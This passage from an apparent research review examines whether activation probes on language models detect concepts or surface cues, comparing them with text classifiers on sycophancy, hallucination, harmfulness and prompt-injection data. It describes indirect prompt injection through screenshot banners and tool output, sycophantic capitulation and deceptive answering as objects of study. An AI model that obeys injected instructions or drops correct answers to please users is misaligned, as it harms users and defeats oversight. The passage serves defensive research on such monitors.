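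The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that measured performance can be a poor guide to information. They compared BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a fastText vector for the word alone. The fastText vector is a genuine partial input, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. In theory, BERT's vector contains at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data. If a measured gap can have the wrong sign even when one input is genuinely partial, then neither a gap nor parity between a probe and a text classifier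 reliably measures how much information their inputs contain.

### The text classifier in a study of sycophancy

The inequality is a useful check on claims that a probe finds something that isn't in the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gives up its position because the user objects. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant disagrees. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study writes the final reply. GPT-5 labelled the conversations as sycophantic or not. The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the token that ends the conversation.

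As a control, Baez and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier. These are the AUCs for both:

| Model | Type of claim | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Baez and colleagues infer from the larger gaps for Llama that its activations contain "some information beyond what is present in the text". This cannot be true of the text of the whole conversation, because Llama computed the activations from it. Information from elsewhere would not have helped much to predict these labels either, because GPT-5 had assigned them by reading the conversations.

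The claim could be true of the responses alone. Baez and colleagues trained TF-IDF on "the text of the responses", while the hidden state could draw on all four messages. Their baseline therefore lacked the earlier messages and could use only word statistics. Either limitation could produce a gap of 0.08, even if the probe used nothing beyond the text of the four messages.

The missing messages may not explain much of the gap. The assistant disagreed with the user at first in every conversation, and many sycophantic replies are recognisable without context, such as one that begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" But a reply that argues for a view without openly conceding anything may be a retreat or a restatement, depending on what the assistant said before. Training a second TF-IDF classifier on whole conversations would help separate the two explanations. If this classifier's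 performance came closer to the probe's, the earlier messages would account for part of the gap. Any remaining gap would have to come from the functions rather than the input.

For Gemma, where the scores nearly match, Baez and colleagues write that the result raises "the possibility" that the probe partly relies on surface features, and the scores don't support a much stronger claim.

### What determines the label

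The interpretation of a text classifier's success also depends on what determines the label. When the label describes content, such as whether a request is harmful, the text determines the label except where annotators disagree. If a text classifier does well, the words are enough to predict the label on this dataset, whether they are surface cues or part of what makes a request harmful.

An author's intent is different because the text is only evidence of it. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can both ask how to open a door without a key, and no classifier can tell them apart if they use the same words. The data processing inequality limits the probe as much as it limits any text classifier. If a text classifier succeeds, people with different intentions wrote differently in this dataset, perhaps because hired testers wrote the malicious prompts and ordinary users wrote the harmless ones.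 Parity may also mean that the probe and the text classifier have both extracted all the information about intent that the text contains. If the labels come from annotators who saw only the prompts, they record how the text reads, so they are content labels even if the dataset calls them intent labels.

Some probes predict a model's own state or later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The label then depends on the model's weights, and often on chance, because models usually sample their words at random. A text classifier can still learn from past refusals which topics the model refuses. Its success shows that the behaviour is predictable from the prompt, but the hidden state may still contain a decision to refuse, since a decision that follows from the topic would be just as predictable from it. If the researcher records the hidden state after the model has begun its answer,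 the state also reflects the words sampled so far, so a classifier that gets only the prompt does have less input than the probe.

In other datasets, the label depends on how the examples were constructed. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) studied six datasets for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A score based only on the TF-IDF similarity of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three. On the remaining two datasets, where models had answered freely, the AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance.

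Hussain and Kantarcioglu explicitly infer from parity that a method uses shortcuts. They flag every method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the text score, and write that any internal-state method with a similar score on HaluEval is "detecting lexical phrasing patterns in the prompt". This inference has the same gap as Step 4 of the argument from parity. Elsewhere they say that such a method is at best "re-encoding information already present in the prompt text". By the data processing inequality, this is true of every probe on a model that receives only text, including a flawless one.

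Their other results are better evidence. Several methods that scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on the four datasets fell to near chance once the artifact was gone. On HaluBench, one of the datasets with free answers, the text score was at chance but two supervised probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.91, so the probes use something there other than the cue that the text score measures.

### A label that marks only a banner

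*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) and *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describe a probe for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* points out that the label marks only whether an "injection surface", the place where an attack would appear, is present. It does not mark whether the text there is malicious or whether the attack worked. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* gives the details for the same model, benchmark and AUC.

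The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received screenshots and text from recorded web-browsing tasks. In one condition, the researchers added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot per task. A linear probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. In two other conditions, they put the instruction in the text description of the page or in a tool's output, and the probes reached AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771, respectively.

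They compared each probe with a logistic regression on four numbers: the position of the step, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. This baseline had an AUC of 1.000 for both kinds of text injection. The difference in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with inserted text, so it alone determines the label. But the model never received the clean version alongside the altered one, so the baseline had an input that the probe lacked, which is the opposite of a partial-input baseline. The baseline's perfect score reveals a flaw in the test, but the probe, which scored much lower, can't have used the difference in length.

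Harmless text insertions of roughly the same length give more direct evidence about these two probes. The probes tended to rank them above the malicious ones, with AUCs of 0.355 and 0.362 for telling malicious from harmless, so they had evidently not learned to recognise malicious instructions.

For the banner, the four numbers reached only 0.614, so they do not account for the probe's 0.998. The researchers therefore replaced the malicious text and kept the position, font and colour of the banner the same. They then ran the original probe on the new screenshots without retraining it:

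| Content of the banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC for telling the malicious banner from it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe fired on scrambled characters as reliably as on the attack, so the 0.998 is not evidence that it detects malicious instructions. It responds mainly to text in a banner, which is correct according to its label. This is a shortcut only relative to the concept a reader would expect the label to mark.

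The probe may still be partly sensitive to content, since it usually scored the malicious banner higher than a harmless instruction. Li, Fan and Zhuang used only five harmless instructions and 20 test tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.327 to 0.647. They therefore also reject the claim that the probe ignores content altogether. All of this evidence came from running the probe on altered inputs, so a text classifier could not have produced it.

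### Withholding the context from the probed model

A true partial-input test for a probe must withhold from the language model something the label depends on. Magata and Shimomura did this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* for probes that detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system looks up documents and a language model answers a question from them. An answer counts as hallucinated if the documents don't support it, so the label depends on the relation between two texts, as in NLI. The answer corresponds to the hypothesis and the documents to the premise.

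Magata and Shimomura fed the model finished answers instead of letting it write its own (teacher forcing). They recorded its internal states under three conditions: with only the answer, with the question and the answer, and with the question, the retrieved context and the answer. Unlike a comparison with a text classifier, this design can keep the probed model and the type of features the same, so any loss of performance comes from the missing input.

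One of their datasets was PHANTOM, which *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes as questions about company filings with the US securities regulator, paired with faithful and hallucinated answers. The context can be up to 30,000 tokens long. With the full input, a probe on the dynamics of the hidden states reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. AUPRC summarises what share of the flagged examples are real cases as the threshold varies. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of real cases in the data.

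The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above baseline:

(AUPRC with answer only − baseline) / (AUPRC with full input − baseline) = 0.806.

If half the examples were real cases and guessing was the baseline, the answer-only AUPRC would be about 0.88. So a detector that seems to check answers against a long financial document can get most of its score without the document. Magata and Shimomura call this a "mixed regime" because adding the question and the context still improved the result. In a harder test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false answers, the answer alone scored nearly as well as the full input. On TruthfulQA, a collection of short human-written answers without retrieved documents, the answer alone was much less informative.

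The 80.6% is a ratio of scores, not the share of the probe's decisions that depend on the answer. When the context is present, the model may compare the answer with the context and the probe may use the result, even on examples it could have classified from the answer alone. The same limit applies to hypothesis-only baselines in NLI. But the audit shows more than a text classifier with the same score would, because the cue has to be present in the model's internal states in a form a probe can use.

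The same design would work for other safety probes whose labels depend on more than one part of the input. One could hide the assistant's first answer from the model when testing a sycophancy probe, or hide the user's request when testing a probe for harmful replies. A single prompt with a content label is harder to divide, but one could cut off XSTest's questions after "How can I kill a", since those words don't determine whether the question is dangerous. If a probe on the truncated prompts still predicted the labels of the full questions, the dataset would have an artifact in the strict NLI sense.

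### When the text classifier is a language model

So far, "text-only" has mostly meant word counts. Many newer baselines are language models or use embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text. Step 1 of the argument from parity is false for these baselines, because their scores need not come from surface cues even though their input is only text.

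Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts were safe. A model that answers this question is also a text-only classifier, though an extreme case. If a probe on its hidden states is as accurate as the model's answers, nobody would conclude that the probe must be counting words.

As the text classifier gets stronger, parity becomes weaker evidence that the probe relies on surface cues. If a large language model matches a probe, that shows only that the text is enough to make the prediction, and by the data processing inequality, the text contains at least as much information about the label as the hidden state does. A strong baseline instead tests whether the prediction requires access to this particular model's internal states.

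Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked that question about methods in which a second language model describes a first model's activations in words. They call knowledge privileged if one can get it only by inspecting a model's internal states, not by prompting it. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the better of two methods averaged 0.64 accuracy with Llama, and so did Llama when given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.61. Li and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot show whether the methods reveal privileged knowledge. They do not conclude that the methods rely on keywords, and the result gives no reason to think so.

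A strong text reader does not always beat a probe. *SIRIN* (2026) compares several kinds of hallucination detectors. On answers that Qwen3-4B wrote to SQuAD 2.0 questions, probes reached an AUROC of up to 78.4 out of 100. A copy of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to judge answers reached 87.0, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.6 without task-specific training. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of answers by RAG systems, the best probe reached 88.0, while fine-tuned text encoders reached 80.2 to 81.6.

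All these detectors use text or something a model computed from text, so the changes in rank reflect differences in functions and training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth show how much these differences matter. None of their 22 methods, including the supervised probes, did significantly better than chance on a sample of 500 examples.

The same classifier can be a probe of one model and a text-only baseline for another. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran a separate language model, the observer, on a context, a question and another model's answer. They then trained a logistic regression on the observer's hidden states to predict whether the context supports the answer. This classifier is an activation probe of the observer, but it is a text classifier with respect to the model that wrote the answer, because it uses none of that model's internal states.

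Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the observers directly whether the answer had support. In all four models they tested, asking gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. Both methods used the same model and text, so the difference comes from how the label was read out rather than from extra information in the text.

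## When the model itself encodes the surface cue

A language model processes every word of a prompt, so its hidden states normally contain information about the words themselves as well as whatever the model has computed from them. After "How can I kill a Python process?", the last hidden state may encode both that the word "kill" occurred and that the question is about software. A linear probe can put weight on either or both, and a text classifier's score doesn't show which the probe uses.

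### Where a cue can enter

Someone who calls "kill" a surface cue in a harmfulness probe may be making a claim about any of four places:

| Place | What is true if the cue is there | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | "Kill" occurs mostly in harmful prompts | Word counts or a text classifier |
| Model's representation | The hidden state reveals whether the prompt contains "kill" | A probe trained to predict the word |
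| Probe's weights | The word's trace in the hidden state raises the probe's score | Running the probe on prompts with and without the word |
| Model's behaviour | The word makes the model more likely to refuse | Running the model on prompts with and without the word |

Parity is evidence only about the dataset. A word that predicts the label there may leave no usable information in the hidden state that the probe reads, or the probe may give that information no weight. The word may also influence the probe but not the model's answers.

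Models often represent things they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small NLI models on a part of MultiNLI in which the main verb of every premise and hypothesis was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes on the models' sentence vectors could distinguish past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy (chance is 50%). Probes on models trained on the same number of ordinary examples reached 80% to 83%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy was only 60% to 63%.

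The word "kill" can likewise leave a trace in a hidden state that the model does not use. A probe that picks up this trace uses a shortcut to detect harmfulness, but it correctly reads something the model represents.

### The layer comparison by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues have some evidence about the models' representations that their Naive Bayes baseline could not provide. They trained probes on hidden states from the first, middle and last layers of three models, using benign prompts from Alpaca and malicious ones from BeaverTailsEval. They then tested each probe on held-out prompts from the same two collections and on AdvBench, which was not in the training data. These are the accuracies in percent:

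| Model | Test set | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | same collections | 94.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same collections | 97.9 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | same collections | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

The probes at the first layer already reach 94.2% to 97.9%, although the model has done little by then to work out what a request means. The hidden states therefore probably contain simple cues to the label almost from the start, in a form that a linear classifier can use. Step 4 of the argument from parity requires this and a second condition, that fitting gives the cue more weight than the concept when both are available. We can't infer the second condition for a last-layer probe from the first-layer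 scores, because that probe has its own weights and reads a different hidden state.

Probe results vary more across layers than Wang and colleagues suggest. They take similar results across layers as further support for their view that probes learn superficial patterns. For Gemma, however, the error rate falls from 5.8% in the first layer to 0.4% in the last, or from about 12 errors to one on a test set of 200 prompts. The last-layer probe must be using something that the first-layer probe lacks, which could be the concept or just a cleaner version of the cues. On AdvBench, probes on later layers also caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of the malicious prompts.

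All the probes missed more than half of the AdvBench prompts, so they failed as detectors there, but it is less clear what they had learned. AdvBench contains no benign prompts, so accuracy is the share of prompts that score above the threshold. This share would also be low if a probe gave everything in the new data lower scores but still ranked AdvBench prompts above harmless ones. Tsatsos found that thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts got lower scores.

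*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with AUROCs of about 0.9 for harmful intent in both early and final layers, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion: that information relevant to harm is present early and remains accessible. High scores in every layer are consistent with both readings, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

It helps to change the data as well as the layer. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes at every layer of two models, first on AdvBench and Alpaca and then on XSTest, where the two classes have similar wording. Prompt length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.688 on AdvBench and Alpaca, but only 0.534 on XSTest. The best layer for AdvBench and Alpaca was 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. For XSTest, the best layers were 23 and 20, respectively.

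Balani and Panda suggest that a concept takes more computation than a surface cue. The result fits this, although the best layer is an unreliable measure when several layers may score close to the maximum. In English, the best XSTest probes had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, so the later layers contain information that separates prompts with similar wording. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca could reach a near-perfect score without using that information.

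### A concept that the probe may not have selected

Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were malicious, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers and giving no labelled examples (zero-shot classification). The models were right on 99.8% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca and Dolly, 99.2% to 99.8% from AdvBench and 96.5% to 99.5% from HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge.

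By the standard of the parity argument, Wang and colleagues could not draw this conclusion. Word counts also separate collections like these well, so a model might get such scores by reacting to alarming words. If a probe's 98% is no evidence that it detects harmfulness, then a model's 99% on the same kind of data is not much better evidence. The zero-shot models are less likely to depend on quirks of a particular collection, because nobody fitted them to these labels. But Wang and colleagues did not ask the models about prompts where alarming words don't indicate a harmful request, such as those in XSTest.

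A model's answer to a direct question also doesn't show what a probe could have detected without the question. In the zero-shot test, the prompt includes instructions to judge safety, and the model may work out the answer only because of them. The probes read hidden states from prompts without such instructions. So the zero-shot result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that information about harmfulness was available to the probes.

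Even if the concept is available, a probe may give it little weight. Suppose that only two numbers in the hidden state matter. One is +*a* if the prompt contains "kill" and −*a* if it doesn't. The other is +*b* if the request is harmful and −*b* if it isn't. In the training data, all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones contain "kill". An SVM looks for the smallest weights that still give every harmful prompt a score of at least +1 and every harmless prompt a score of at most −1. Here the solution is

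*w* = (*a*, *b*) / (*a*² + *b*²).

The weights are proportional to how strongly the model represents the word and the harm. Every training prompt gets a score of exactly +1 or −1, so the probe is perfect on the training data whatever *a* and *b* are. The Python question contains the word but is harmless, so its score is

(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

If the trace of the word is twice as strong as the trace of the harm (*a* = 2, *b* = 1), the score is +0.6 and the probe wrongly flags the question. If the strengths are reversed (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), the score is −0.6 and the probe correctly leaves it unflagged. Both probes use both numbers. In either case, a text classifier would also be perfect on the training data.

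### When the model acts on the cue

Researchers have to run the model to find out whether a cue affects its behaviour. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had all answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. They also took harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word they expected not to matter changed refusals by at most 2 points.

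A further test on Qwen3.5-4B added ten words from the extreme end of the ranking to 20 harmless prompts that the model otherwise almost never refused. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the user's request, so it may have been responding to what it took to be a different request rather than just reacting to a keyword.

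In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager and asked for film and TV recommendations. They changed one phrase in the request, for example from "a good movie" to "an explicit movie". The share of unsuitable answers fell by 15 to 57 points in five models, mostly because those models refused more often. The drop was not statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose by 57 to 60 points.

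Misra and colleagues also copied the hidden states at the changed word from one version of the prompt into the other. This affected the answers in early layers but not from the middle layers on. They suggest that the models' safety behaviour may rely partly on associations with single words. Another possibility is that by the middle layers the models had already passed the word's information to later tokens, so changing it at its original position no longer affected the answers. As Misra and colleagues acknowledge, the new word may also change the meaning of the request, since asking for an explicit film is different from asking for a good one.

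Models may acquire such habits in safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful parts of harmful training prompts and examined the remaining wording. In the models' hidden states, harmless questions that the models refused were closer to this wording than those they answered.

A model may refuse because of a cue and still represent the request as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models that add a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. The study examined hidden states at the last token of the message and at the last formatting token. At each position, it computed one average for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it answered. It then checked which average was closer to the hidden states from the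 model's mistakes, which were harmless prompts that it refused and harmful prompts that it answered.

Harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused mostly resembled the harmless average at the last token of the message, but they resembled the refused harmful prompts at the last formatting token. Harmful prompts that the model had answered showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mainly encode harmfulness at the last message token and refusal at the last formatting token.

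They also changed the hidden states along each direction while the model answered a question about harm. For example, they gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction switched the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore make a model decline a request without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

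A probe may pick up different information at different token positions. If a model wrongly refuses the Python question, a probe at the last token of the message may still label the question correctly, while a probe at the last formatting token may flag it as harmful because the model is about to refuse. The second probe would be wrong according to the harmfulness label, but it would accurately reflect the model's own error.

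*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* supports the separation with a different method. AUROCs for harmful intent differed by at most 0.003 between ordinary chat models and versions whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The paper also fitted two directions to the same layer, one using the last token and the other using the maximum over all the prompt's tokens. The directions were about 73° apart, but each still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other kind of input. So even if one probe relies on a certain cue, an equally accurate probe on the same layer may not.

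### Directions that detect a behaviour but don't control it

Researchers often test whether a model uses what a probe reads by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model runs. With ŵ for the direction, scaled to length one, the new hidden state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · ŵ) ŵ.

The original probe then gives every prompt the same score. If the model's behaviour stays the same, it evidently did not depend on that direction.

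*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applied this test to directions that predict whether a model will flip its answer. A direction with a probe score of 0.632 predicted the label significantly better than chance, but removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect. Removing the best direction, which scored 0.778, reduced the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points.

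Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that reads whether Gemma 2 9B treats a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which represents each of the model's hidden states as a sum of a few active features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have given fewer than one.

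Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the rankings came from half of the statements and the test used the other half. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-specific ones changed 8.5%. This is one probe on one model that was instructed to answer deceptively, but it shows that a probe can put much of its weight on features that matter little to the model's answer.

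A model may still use a property even if removing a direction that encodes it doesn't change the model's behavior. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that removing a single direction doesn't erase the information, because a new probe may find it along other directions. After removing the direction found at the last token, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* fitted a new one and still got an average AUROC of 0.780. A model that keeps refusing after such a removal may be using the remaining information, so the test shows only that the model doesn't need that particular direction.

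### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the word "kill" appears in 475 of the harmful and 25 of the harmless ones. One probe flags every prompt with the word and no others. It therefore labels 475 prompts of each class correctly and scores 95%. Another probe tracks harmfulness but makes 25 mistakes in each class, so it also scores 95%. Now give both probes 100 new harmless prompts that contain the word and 100 new harmful prompts that don't:

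| | Probe that reads the word | Probe that reads the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, out of 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| New harmless prompts with "kill" flagged, out of 100 | 100 | about 5 |
| New harmful prompts without "kill" missed, out of 100 | 100 | about 5 |

The figure of about 5 assumes that the second probe's mistakes are unrelated to the word, so it also errs on 5% of the new prompts. On the original test set, the two probes catch the same number of prompts and wrongly flag the same number, so they have the same F1 and match on every other measure that depends only on these counts. A text classifier that uses only the word "kill" also scores 95%, so it is at parity with both probes.

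The original test set hides the difference because only 50 of its 1,000 prompts separate the word from the concept. The probe that reads the word gets all 50 wrong, but it makes up for this by getting the other 950 right. It would do much worse in a programmers' help forum, where harmless questions about killing processes are common.

A third probe might follow the word on a random half of the prompts and the concept on the other half. It would also score about 95% on the original test set, and it would flag 52 or 53 of the 100 new harmless prompts. A probe that scores 95% on the original test set could therefore rely on the word entirely, partly or not at all.

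### Situations that produce parity

Parity can arise in at least four ways:

- The probe and the text classifier may use the same cue. The argument from parity assumes this case, in which both respond to "kill" and will fail on the same kinds of prompts.
- They may use different cues. In one comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca, all the AdvBench prompts ended in a punctuation mark and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. The tool that Wang and colleagues used to count words ignores punctuation by default. If their copies of the two collections had the same quirk, a probe could have used the full stop while Naive Bayes used the vocabulary.
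- The cue and the concept may coincide, either because they rarely come apart in the dataset or because the word is part of what the label means. When *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* attributes the success of TF-IDF on toxicity data to slurs, it names a cue that also makes a text toxic. A good toxicity probe should respond to slurs.
- The probe may use a mixture of cue and concept. On OR-Bench, where Tsatsos's Llama probe barely beat the text classifier, his probes on four base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. A pure reader of alarming words would probably have flagged both groups about equally often, and a good reader of harmfulness would have flagged very few of the harmless prompts.

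These situations call for different remedies. A developer can delete final punctuation from the data before training, but deleting slurs would remove part of what a toxicity probe should detect. If a probe uses both alarming words and the concept it is meant to detect, training it on more harmless prompts that contain such words may shift weight from the words to the concept.

### What parity does take away

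Parity still supports the weak conclusion that the score alone is no evidence that the probe detects harmfulness, even if it does. A researcher who claims that the probe detects harmfulness needs other evidence, for example from prompts whose wording makes them seem more or less harmful than they are.

The probe has also shown no accuracy advantage on that distribution of prompts, so a developer who expects similar prompts in deployment can't justify the probe by its accuracy. The word-count classifier may be the better choice, because it doesn't need access to the model's internal states and anyone can inspect its weights word by word.

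This holds only for the measure on which the two are equal. The probe and the text classifier can have equal AUROCs but different catch rates, so a developer who can tolerate very few false alarms should compare them at a strict threshold before deciding that the probe adds nothing.

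## Measuring what the probe adds to the text classifier's predictions

Most comparisons between probes and text classifiers subtract one score from the other, as Kazei does and as Baez and colleagues do. At parity the difference is zero, whether the probe repeats the text classifier's answers or gets different prompts right. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can train a new classifier on the text classifier's predictions, then retrain it with the probe's predictions added and measure how much better the new classifier predicts the label.

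### Subtraction and conditioning

Hewitt and colleagues call this method conditional probing. They write φ(X) for the hidden state that a model computes from a text X, B for the baseline's input, and Perf for performance on held-out data. Subtraction, which they call baselined probing, computes

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B).

Conditional probing computes

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where [B; φ(X)] is the two lists of numbers joined end to end. The zeros only fill the place of the hidden state, and a classifier trained on B alone would do as well.

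In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt compares subtraction with conditional probing, using a sentence that contains "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline that knows each word but not its context labels 75% of the parts of speech correctly, because it has to give "record" the same label both times. Hewitt then imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where it differs from the word's most common one. On its own, this representation gets 25% right. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the representation's gives −50 points, as if the representation were worthless. But a classifier that has both inputs gets every word right, so conditional probing gives a gain of 25 points over the baseline.

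Hewitt and colleagues base the method on usable information. With V for the family of functions that a classifier may use, such as all linear classifiers, the uncertainty that remains about the label Y when such a classifier knows B is the V-entropy,

H_V(Y given B) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*(B)[Y] for any *f* in V,

where *f*(B)[Y] is the probability that *f* gives to the correct label. The quantity being averaged is the log loss, here in bits. A classifier that always gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a log loss of one bit, and a classifier that is always certain and right has a log loss of zero. The conditional V-information is the reduction in uncertainty when the classifier also gets the hidden state:

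I_V(φ(X) → Y given B) = H_V(Y given B) − H_V(Y given B and φ(X)).

By the data processing inequality, this value would be zero for any probe if V contained every possible function and B were the full text. A positive value for a smaller family of functions therefore reflects the model's computation, not information missing from the text.

In theory the conditional V-information can't be negative, because V has to include functions that ignore an input, as a linear classifier does when it gives that input a weight of zero. For the same reason, a classifier that has both B and φ(X) can do at least as well as one that has only φ(X), so conditioning never gives a smaller result than subtraction. At parity, subtraction gives zero, but the conditional V-information could be anything from zero to all the uncertainty the baseline leaves.

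### Parts of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, an older language model. Its input layer has a vector for each word that ignores context, and two further layers take the context into account. The input layer served as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditioning, layer 1 | Conditioning, layer 2 |
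|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Subtraction suggests that layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about parts of speech than layer 1. Conditioning halves this gap, because about half of it was information that the word alone provides, which a classifier with access to the input layer doesn't need from layer 2.

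RoBERTa gave a similar result. Information about parts of speech declines in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but when measured by conditioning, the information that the word alone does not provide persists much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

For sentiment in layer 1, the table lists 0.17 bits for conditioning and 0.18 for subtraction, although in theory conditioning should never give less. This small discrepancy probably arises because Hewitt and colleagues had to estimate both quantities from limited data. A classifier with more inputs has more weights to fit and can do slightly worse on new examples, so a measured gain can even be negative.

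### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose that half the prompts in a test set are harmful, and that a text classifier and a probe each answer "harmful" or "harmless" with 90% accuracy in both classes. With only the text classifier's answer, the remaining uncertainty about the label is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

If the probe always gives the same answer as the text classifier, it adds nothing and the gain is 0 bits.

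Now suppose that their errors are independent given the label. They are both right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82), which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. On the other 18% they disagree, and since they are equally reliable, the label is a coin flip with one bit of uncertainty. The average is

0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits,

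so the probe's gain is 0.21 bits. If the two classifiers never made an error on the same prompt, the gain would be larger still:

| Errors of the two classifiers | Uncertainty with text classifier | Uncertainty with both | Gain | Best accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 90% |
| Independent given the label | 0.469 | 0.258 | 0.211 | 90% |
| Never on the same prompt | 0.469 | 0.200 | 0.269 | 90% |

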